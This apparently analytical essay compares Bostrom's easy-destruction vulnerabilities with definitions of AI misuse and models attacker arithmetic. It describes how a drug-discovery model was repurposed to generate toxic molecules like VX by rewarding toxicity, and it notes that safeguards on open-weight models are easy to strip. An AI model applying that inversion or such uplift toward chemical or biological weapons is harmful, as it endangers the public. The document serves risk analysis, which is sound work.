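# Easy-destruction technologies and AI misuse: two ways of sorting and ranking AI-enabled harm

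## The two ways of classifying technological risk

An easy-destruction technology is one so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to use it would very probably devastate civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he calls it a Type-1 vulnerability. AI misuse is harm caused by a person's deliberate harmful or unethical use of an AI system, though definitions differ on borderline cases. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both involve a malicious person with a dangerous tool, but they come from different classifications. Bostrom was asking which inventions a civilization like the present one could not survive. Writers on AI misuse were classifying the ways AI goes wrong, largely by what the people involved intended.

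### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and none can be put back. He defines "technology" broadly enough that it could include an ideology or a way of organizing people. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that ruins the civilization that invents it, unless something unusual prevents that. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

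His hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He does not claim to know this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

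The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands and has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, global governance is weak, and no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely: many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them.

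Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. No documented harm from AI comes close to this threshold, so applying his test to AI means asking what a system would make possible, and for whom.

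He sorts the possible black balls into four types.

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy for individuals or small groups that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom imagines that the physicists of the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to do it. His example is a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines, so that whoever struck first could expect to come through relatively unscathed.
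- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Here he supposes a climate so sensitive that the usual emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith bring on the disaster by bad luck. A physics experiment might, for instance, start a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

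The types differ in how unusual people's motives must be for the harm to occur. Only someone with quite unusual values would blow up a city when doing so would also badly harm him, so a Type-1 vulnerability arises only if destructive power spreads very widely, enough to reach such people. In both kinds of Type-2, ordinary self-interest or fear is enough. Type-0 requires no ill will, and Bostrom remarks that one could see it as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people is zero.

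His term "empowered actors" covers everyone who has the skill, materials and access to cause a given kind of destruction with a technology. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when enough of them also belong to the apocalyptic residual for devastation to follow. How many is enough depends on how much damage each person can do.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By the time Bostrom's paper appeared, most AI policy discussions divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had proposed adding a third category, structure, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay on the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

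In their account, accidents are harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is the possibility that people use AI unethically. Their examples include fake video and audio for political disruption, and small autonomous drones that carry explosives. They call malicious uses "the clearest cases", which implies that misuse also includes less clear ones, where somebody uses AI wrongly without meaning harm.

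Structural risk is harder to define than misuse or accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that those two categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Technology can also raise risk by changing the situation in which everybody acts. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped cause a war that many of them entered defensively, although the trains ran exactly as intended. Looking at structure means asking how a technology changes incentives and the surrounding environment. One question on their list is whether it produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse", meaning abilities with both good and harmful uses that could spread easily to many people.

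Zwetsloot and Dafoe place the easy spread of dangerous ability, which is central to Bostrom's Type-1, under structure, and the person who then does the damage under misuse. The line is blurred even within their essay, since their description of misuse also mentions dual-use technology and measures to keep powerful AI out of unethical hands. Still, their reason for adding structure as a third category fits Type-1 well. Under misuse, they consider how to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access. Under structure, they assume that the level of risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently, and they compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than who set it off. The same reasoning applies to Type-1, because dissuading one member of the apocalyptic residual would leave the others.

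But most of their structural cases involve well-meaning, competent people under pressure, which is closer to Type-2. In the main case, AI makes a state's nuclear forces easier to find, which tempts a nervous government to strike early. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's safe first strike, with a new cause.

A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, deals with the overlap by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category. Suppose researchers publish powerful language models because careers and journals reward publication, and propagandists then use the models to flood the internet with falsehoods. The incentives are a structural cause and the propagandists are misusing AI, so both descriptions apply. This approach seems better, and it means that finding misuse in a case does not settle whether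 the spread of capability was also to blame.

### How much bad intent misuse requires

Later writers mostly narrowed the idea. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They exclude accidents and incompetent use because these lack intention. They acknowledge that what counts as "harmful" depends on values, which makes misuse a contentious and political concept, and they try to keep to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. They include authoritarian surveillance, though the government responsible would presumably describe it as keeping order.

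*International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intergovernmentally backed survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses a similar classification. Its categories are misuse, in which actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues say that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

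The definitions differ on AI companion apps. Some developers tune these apps to keep users engaged, and Bengio and colleagues report studies in which such products fostered psychological dependence. If a company knows this and continues because engagement is profitable, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition can cover its conduct, which may fairly be called unethical. Anderljung and Hazell's definition probably excludes it, because the company is seeking revenue and the harm is a by-product. Bengio and colleagues' definition would exclude it too, yet they discuss the problem in their section on manipulation, which is in the part of the survey on malicious use. They acknowledge that some of the harms in that section are unintentional. This placement is slightly inconsistent, but it is hard to see where else the material could go without splitting one subject in two.

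Auditors still have a practical reason to classify risks by intent. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for people who audit AI systems, groups intentional harmful use with attacks on AI systems and ordinary security weaknesses, and puts unintentional failures in a separate reliability class. Its stated reason is that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Anticipating an adversary differs from looking for bugs because an adversary whose first attempt fails will try something else.

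None of these definitions says anything about how many people could do the same thing, or how large the harm must be.

### Negligence

A definition based on intent also leaves a wide gap between intended harm and unforeseeable harm. A company that releases a risky system because its rivals are about to release theirs does not want to hurt anyone, but it can foresee that someone might get hurt.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected on this point in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). He argued that calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the technology, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they had nefarious purposes and got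 what they wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept some existential risk in exchange for a large personal benefit. He considers most existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people can call something an accident and still blame the company behind it, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, as if the situation were at fault rather than any particular person or organization. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the more accurate description. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution. He later added that he objected mainly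 to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy.

Much of this dispute is about connotations, and Shah seems to be right about ordinary usage. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned lots of blame. But the gap remains even without the disputed word. Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between outcomes that an AI's designers intended and outcomes that they never wanted, but he came to agree that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for the worst risks. He imagined two countries that each use advanced AI to try to win a war and together kill everyone. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and neither government is necessarily a "bad actor".

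A comment beneath *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a finer scale from law: intent, oblique intent (where the harm is a known side effect), recklessness, negligence, and accident (where nobody could have expected the harm). Misuse and accident are the two ends of this scale, and Krueger's careless developers fall between them.

Bostrom's rule for some of these cases depends on why the actors went ahead, not on who is to blame. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, meaning that the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to agree among themselves, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the downsides. If they went ahead because they feared a rival, the vulnerability is Type-2a. His possible real example is a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer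 must either launch before its system is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Krueger's negligent developer therefore fits Bostrom's scheme, provided that competition drives the negligence and the damage is vast. Simple carelessness at a single firm does not obviously fit.

### Uplift, enabling technologies and open weights

People who fear that AI could bring about a Type-1 vulnerability are often thinking of it as an enabling technology, which does no mass harm itself but makes a destructive technology easier to build or use. Bostrom's example is the DNA synthesis machine, which could help someone make a biological weapon.

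How much help a particular person gets is the uplift: how much more that person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a schematic formula for a user's capability with AI assistance:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system, and $X$ is the outside access that the assisted process has. The function is only a placeholder because nobody has measured it in general, but it shows that uplift depends on both the user and the system. The same model may help a beginner enormously and an expert hardly at all, or the reverse if only the expert can tell its good advice from its bad.

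To derive uplift from this formula, we need a baseline other than what people can do unaided. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares people who have access to an AI system with a relevant baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI. Someone who learns from a chatbot only what a search engine would have told them has gained no uplift, however little they knew before.

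Uplift is the increase in one actor's ability to do something, while capability diffusion is growth in the number of actors who can do it. Open-weight models matter mostly for diffusion. These are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could on a service the developer runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and they permit misuse that nobody can monitor. If that lag holds, abilities now available only through a few companies, which can monitor their customers and close accounts, will be available on private machines within a year.

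Bostrom's test combines uplift and diffusion, and it holds motives fixed. It treats the apocalyptic residual as part of the default condition, to be expected in any large human population. The test is how many of those people a technology would equip, and for how much destruction. The test for misuse is the motive of the particular user. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what he can accomplish. A model may give a medical student and a poisoner the same explanation of how a toxin works, but only the poisoner is misusing it. Misuse is therefore a property of acts, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability is a property of a technology in a certain kind of world. Using AI to forge an invoice is misuse even if one shopkeeper loses only fifty pounds, and a world can be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense before anyone in it has done anything wrong.

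## When a technology counts as easy destruction

By Bostrom's definition, a Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity or the economic equivalent, and a serious risk of it is not enough. A device that let one person kill a hundred thousand others might therefore not qualify.

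Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe put the claim more strongly in an Aeon essay excerpted by Mind Matters (2021). They write that any "sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is virtually certain to lead to" devastation. This is close to true by definition, because a tool that did not lead to devastation would not count as sufficiently easy. The harder question is how easy a tool must be, which depends on how much damage each use does.

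### Ease against destructiveness

For Bostrom, the more destructive a single incident is, the harder a technology can be to use and still count as easy destruction. He illustrates this with imaginary weapons.

In the "very easy nukes" scenario, even the least intelligent person can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Bostrom thinks this would definitely count as easy destruction, because hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city, without having to coordinate or even know of one another. A single bomber could not devastate civilization, since building hundreds of bombs and getting them to hundreds of cities would still be very difficult.

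In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, because the great majority of cities could escape destruction. But the threat would rise substantially from a well-resourced terrorist organization, such as Al-Qaeda in 2001 or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

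In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five people with modest skills again work for a year, but they make a biological agent that kills billions when released at one place. This counts as easy destruction. Bostrom thinks that if only one group had to succeed, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The effort per attack is the same in the last two scenarios, so the difference must come from the number of successes that devastation requires. Suppose that a bomb of a few kilotons kills 50,000 people. Killing 15 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, or 1.2 billion, would then take 24,000 bombs, each with its own team and its own year of work. The biological agent has to work once. Bostrom concludes that a Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is either extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. ("Moderate" here covers the loss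 of a city.)

Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would destroy cities in the easy case, and his reasoning is close to the law of large numbers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do this, out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain many such people. He adds that after the first attack everyone would know it was possible, which makes imitation more likely.

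The number of people with the means to cause destruction matters as much as the number with the motive. In Bostrom's story of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, the physicist Leo Szilard makes the discovery and tries to keep it secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stay silent, he has to explain the danger, which spreads the knowledge. If the government closes the physics departments, physicists wonder why, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Because the ingredients are already in every town, almost anyone who wants to learn how to build the bomb can eventually do so.

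In the real world this group stayed small because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody believes that a non-state actor has ever had one. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) points out how much depends on this one bottleneck. It calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000 at wholesale prices. One American thermonuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, excluding operating costs. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, did not see design as much of an obstacle either. He told the writer John McPhee that a crude weapon was so simple, given the plutonium, that he did not want to describe it.

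### The test as arithmetic

Bostrom gives no formula for his test. One simple way of writing it down, which is not his, is to multiply four quantities:

$$E = N \times r \times q \times D$$

Here $E$ is the expected number of deaths, $N$ is the number of empowered actors, $r$ is the share of them willing to carry out the attack, $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the number of deaths per success. Ease of use affects $N$ and $q$, and destructiveness affects $D$. A technology can reach the threshold with a large $N$ and a modest $D$, or with a small $N$ and a very large $D$. In the previous section's terms, capability diffusion raises $N$ and uplift mostly raises $q$, though uplift also raises $N$ when it makes a beginner capable of the attack.

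Bostrom supplies a value for $r$. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. If all 8 billion people had the means, one in a million would give 8,000 attackers. For these to kill 1.2 billion people, each would have to kill 150,000:

$$\frac{0.15 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000} = 150{,}000$$

If every attempt succeeds, each attacker has to kill 150,000 people, which a bomb in a fair-sized city could do. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each successful bomb has to kill 1.5 million. If, in addition, only one person in a hundred can make the bomb, there are 80 attackers and 8 expected successes, and each success has to kill 150 million people, which no single bomb would do.

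The same arithmetic helps to explain Bostrom's hesitation over moderately easy nukes. Suppose all 8,000 willing people are semi-skilled and manage to find one another. They could form 1,600 teams of five, each making one bomb a year. At 50,000 deaths a bomb, they would kill 80 million people a year and take fifteen years to reach 1.2 billion. The real death toll would surely be far lower, since many of the willing would never meet four others and the police would be looking for them throughout.

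The formula counts only deaths, but a campaign of nuclear terrorism might halve world output well before it killed 15 per cent of humanity. In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, which would be ruinous even if far fewer people died. The formula also leaves out how its four quantities affect one another. In particular, $r$ rises as the act becomes less destructive, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

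There is a more basic gap between the formula and the definition, which requires devastation to be extremely likely. Expected deaths can reach 1.2 billion without that. A technology with a 15 per cent chance of killing everybody, and otherwise no effect, has expected deaths of exactly 1.2 billion, yet devastation would probably not happen. The average is a good guide when there are thousands of separate attacks, because the successes and failures even out. When a single success is enough, as in bio-doom, the better quantity is the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts:

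$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With 100 attempts and a 5 per cent chance of success each, $P$ is about 99 per cent. With 10 attempts it is 40 per cent. If a technology attracts ten attempts a year, $P$ rises from 40 per cent after one year to 99 per cent after ten, so it matters how long a vulnerability stays open. Bostrom describes this period as starting with the dangerous discovery and ending when either protective technology makes the damage tolerable or people lose the ability to carry out the attack. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable.

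The 99 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that some step is beyond every team, and that otherwise each team has a 10 per cent chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 5 per cent, but the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is now only about 50 per cent, because in half the cases all 100 teams fail at the same step. Much of the dispute about real technologies is over whether such a step exists. If it does, adding attackers does not make success more likely.

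### Why halving the residual does so little

Bostrom argues that halving the number of would-be mass murderers would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by something like 5 or 10 per cent, whereas under the expected-deaths formula it would halve the danger.

The argument depends on uncertainty about how destructive the next such technology would be. Let $K$ be the number of willing attackers needed to cause devastation. $K$ might be 1 for an extremely destructive technology and in the thousands for a bomb that can destroy a city. Bostrom proposes a roughly uniform prior on $K$ in log space, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range, so $K$ is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 1,000 and 10,000.

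Now let $R$ be the present number of attackers who have both the means and the will, and suppose that a Type-1 vulnerability has arisen, so that $K$ is no greater than $R$. If half of the attackers disappear, devastation no longer follows only where $K$ lies between $R/2$ and $R$. For any smaller $K$, the remaining half are still enough. With $K$ spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to $R$, the probability of landing in that top sliver is

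$$\frac{\log_{10} R - \log_{10}(R/2)}{\log_{10} R} = \frac{\log_{10} 2}{\log_{10} R}$$

If $R$ is 10,000, the range covers four orders of magnitude, which gives 0.301 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent. The earlier estimate of 8,000 attackers gives 7.7 per cent. A range of three orders of magnitude gives 10 per cent and a range of six gives 5 per cent, which fits Bostrom's figures. Halving the risk when $R$ is 10,000 would require cutting the residual a hundredfold.

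Bostrom's own illustration is, if anything, bleaker. He imagines a technology that lets an average individual kill at least a million people, and treats tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive per attacker as about equally likely. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200, 120, 12, 2 and 1 successful attackers respectively. If most attempts succeeded, 4,000 attackers would be more than enough in all five cases, so halving the residual from 8,000 would achieve nothing. The 5 to 10 per cent figure arises only if the range also includes technologies for which the present residual is barely large enough.

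The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. If $K$ were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10,000, halving the residual would halve the risk. But that prior would put 90 per cent of the probability above 1,000, and it is hard to believe that nearly every dangerous invention happens to need about as many attackers as the world has. The log-uniform prior is a crude way to express ignorance about the scale of $K$, but it seems more reasonable.

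Bostrom allows an exception for the early years of a technology that only specialists can use. Suppose 10,000 people worldwide have the right training and laboratory, and one in a million is willing. The expected number of attackers is then 0.01, so there is probably none. In this case, halving the willing share would almost halve the risk, and better screening of laboratory staff could gain a few years. The argument about the residual therefore applies to technologies that have spread widely.

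### Whether destruction is getting easier

A tiny minority would be enough if a technology of the right kind arrived, but whether one will arrive is a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people in the technology industry claimed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

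He added two remarks in support. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. In the formula, $D$ rose enormously over the centuries, but only the few organizations that could build and maintain the deadliest weapons had access to them.

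A reader of Hanson's post objected that a thief does not pay for a weapon. The objection shows that cost per death is an imperfect measure of who has access to weapons. Still, there is no recorded case of a non-state actor obtaining a nuclear weapon.

Hanson's evidence counts against the idea that the world is sliding gradually towards easy mass destruction. It has less force against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only that a single future technology make mass destruction easy. A smooth curve fitted to the historical record in 1935 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

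Nielsen calls what Bostrom fears "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. To show how one might stay hidden, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But burning magnesium can strip oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set off a blaze that crossed the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they learned enough chemistry, after which it would be trivial to do. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example just illustrates how people can think they are safe because they don't know about a danger.

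Nielsen thinks the fact that ruin hasn't already happened by chance is some evidence that simple accidents can't easily cause it, but much weaker evidence that weapons can't. Even over billions of years, random events explore only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones.

He also points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on its surroundings, which complicates Bostrom's wording. Fire is less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials and fire brigades, and whether a new molecule starts a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems cope with it. So $D$ depends on more than the technology, and a society could develop a Type-1 vulnerability without any new invention if it let its defences decay.

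The most serious difficulty Nielsen raises is that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because nobody can search the space of all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Inventing a cheap way to destroy the world would refute the friendly view, though it would not strictly show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Without such an invention, people rely on intuitions from their own fields. Nielsen suspects that physicists and biologists find a hidden danger more plausible than economists do, because they have met many surprising phenomena. He implicitly held the friendly view for most of his life and now takes the vulnerable one seriously, but he presents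 this as a judgement of plausibility.

These replies do not remove Hanson's other worry, that reasoning from very unlikely extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. An extreme scenario that favours stronger government has counterparts that favour weaker government, and it is hard to weigh one against the other. Bostrom concedes that his paper contains almost nothing on the dangers of the measures it considers.

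### How many attackers, and how competent

The arithmetic also depends on many people being willing and some of them being able, and terrorism researchers have examined both assumptions. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree with Bostrom that among 8 billion people, at least a handful of individuals will almost certainly want to destroy humanity. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) listed candidates including apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists who want humanity gone for the sake of the biosphere, and extreme negative utilitarians, who believe the aim of morality is to minimize suffering and so can see killing everybody as a kindness.

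But a lone individual would find it much harder than a group to do harm on this scale, and groups with the motive are likely to be rare. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that nearly everyone in such a group would have to share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of family obligation, romance or the search for thrills, and few of them would help end the world for those reasons. The group would need a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for ending the world. Most believers in a coming apocalypse are content to wait for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted negative utilitarianism.

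This matters most for scenarios that need a team, such as bio-doom. If one person in a million were willing, the chance that five people picked at random were all willing would be one in $10^{30}$. Real groups recruit, so the true chance is much higher, but it can't be derived from Bostrom's one in a million. The risk depends on how many groups make a serious attempt and how likely each is to succeed. With five groups at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one success is about 23 per cent, and with two groups it is just under 10 per cent. To make success 90 per cent likely with only two groups, each would need a chance of about 68 per cent.

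The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose leader came to believe that it had to bring on the apocalypse. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for making earthquakes. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has far exceeded their capability, and they put the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm at "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Their estimate is for human extinction or the global collapse of civilization, a higher bar than Bostrom's, so it does not apply directly to his threshold.

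Bostrom uses the same history as evidence that $r$ is greater than zero, because both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Kallenborn and Ackerman use Aum's failure as evidence that $q$ was low. Both readings can be right. Bostrom stipulates that the task in his bio-doom scenario is moderately easy, and failures at a harder task cannot refute that. They do bear on whether any existing technology resembles his scenario, and so far they suggest that none did when these groups were trying.

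Whether this will last is less clear. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves to threaten all of humanity. They describe a "deskilling" of biotechnology, in which new tools reduce the training and experience the work requires, and they say artificial intelligence and rapid prototyping may lower the barriers considerably. But they also cite experts who think stubborn technical obstacles remain, especially for non-state groups. Their estimate therefore applies to present conditions, which is roughly how Bostrom would want it read.

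In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a constant and proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology produce a significant part of it. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, deradicalization could shrink the residual, while heavy surveillance might enlarge it. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real radicalization, and Ćirković calls for further research.

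Even if Ćirković is right, deradicalization that halved the residual would bring only the modest reduction worked out above under the log-uniform prior. He himself says that the likely benefit is to gain a little time. Growth in the residual would have a similarly modest effect under this prior, though not a harmless one. A tenfold increase would add one more tenfold band of technologies to those that can devastate the world.

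He also suspects that Type-1 vulnerabilities have a logistical threshold, a minimum number of actors who must coordinate. Bostrom's answer for easy nukes is that the hundreds of bombers act separately, but other technologies probably would have such a threshold. Bio-doom already has one, since it takes five people working together for a year, and Bostrom still counts it as a vulnerability.

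## A drug-discovery model turned to designing toxic molecules

The nerve agent that Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo had been known to chemists for more than fifty years, so the cult didn't have to design it. In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that normally uses software to look for drugs for rare and neglected diseases, tested whether AI could design toxic molecules. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had asked the company for a talk on how drug-discovery AI could be misused. The talk was for a conference the laboratory runs every two years on scientific developments that might affect the weapons treaties.

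The company's chief executive was Sean Ekins. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), his talk for an American government seminar, reproduces the email in which he asked a colleague, Fabio Urbina, for examples of such misuse and suggested starting with VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few grains. Their drug-design model normally penalized toxicity. They changed it to reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules within the chosen threshold, including VX. This result is less surprising because they were looking for substances like VX, although the model's training data had not contained it. Many of the other molecules were new, and some had a higher predicted toxicity than VX.

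The company synthesised none of the molecules. The toxicity figures were computer predictions that nobody tested in a laboratory, and nobody was harmed. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins said they had felt uneasy about having run the program at all, and had decided not to narrow the list even by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible.

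Urbina, Ekins and two specialists in weapons policy, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, published the result in 2022 in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their warning also spread the idea, a mild version of the problem that Bostrom gives Szilard. Ekins said in a later talk with the same title as the paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, the authors censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut further details. The paper still went viral. The authors briefed the White House, and Ekins also lists a phone call from the FBI.

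### Whether it was misuse

The team knew it was searching for poisons and did so to warn others. Anderljung and Hazell's definition would exclude this case because the team wanted to produce a warning. Bengio and colleagues' definition would also exclude it because nobody was trying to cause harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition is harder to apply, because somebody could reasonably hold that such a search is unethical whatever the reason for it. The researchers partly conceded this when they wrote that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary". In his later talk, Ekins asked whether they should have published, and advised other scientists to ask before they start whether the work should be done at all. I would not call the experiment misuse on that ground, since the team had a good reason to publish and was careful about what it published, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording does not settle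 the matter.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 treaty banning such weapons, takes a broader view of misuse than any of these writers. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a group of fifteen experts, counts as misuse both the acts of a "nefarious actor" and unintentional acts caused by mistakes, lack of awareness or insufficient expertise. The Collaborations team fits neither description. A student who ran the same search out of curiosity, without knowing what the results were, would probably be misusing AI by the OPCW group's definition, but would not be by Anderljung and Hazell's.

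Suppose a poisoner runs the same program and gets the same 40,000 molecules. If intent is what matters, all four definitions would class this as misuse. Bengio and colleagues refer to using AI "to cause harm", so a strict reader might not call it misuse until he had hurt somebody, but waiting for that would be as strange here as it would be for the police.

The computer's records would look the same in both cases. The OPCW group proposes warning signs for governments, including requests to design highly toxic structures without a legitimate purpose, unusual patterns of queries, and anonymised access to sensitive tools. It also recommends that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals that resemble known agents, so that inspectors can recognise a new one. A drug company, a poisoner and a treaty body could therefore all run much the same search, and to judge whether its purpose was legitimate, anyone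 reading the logs would have to find out who the user was and what they wanted.

### Whether it was easy destruction

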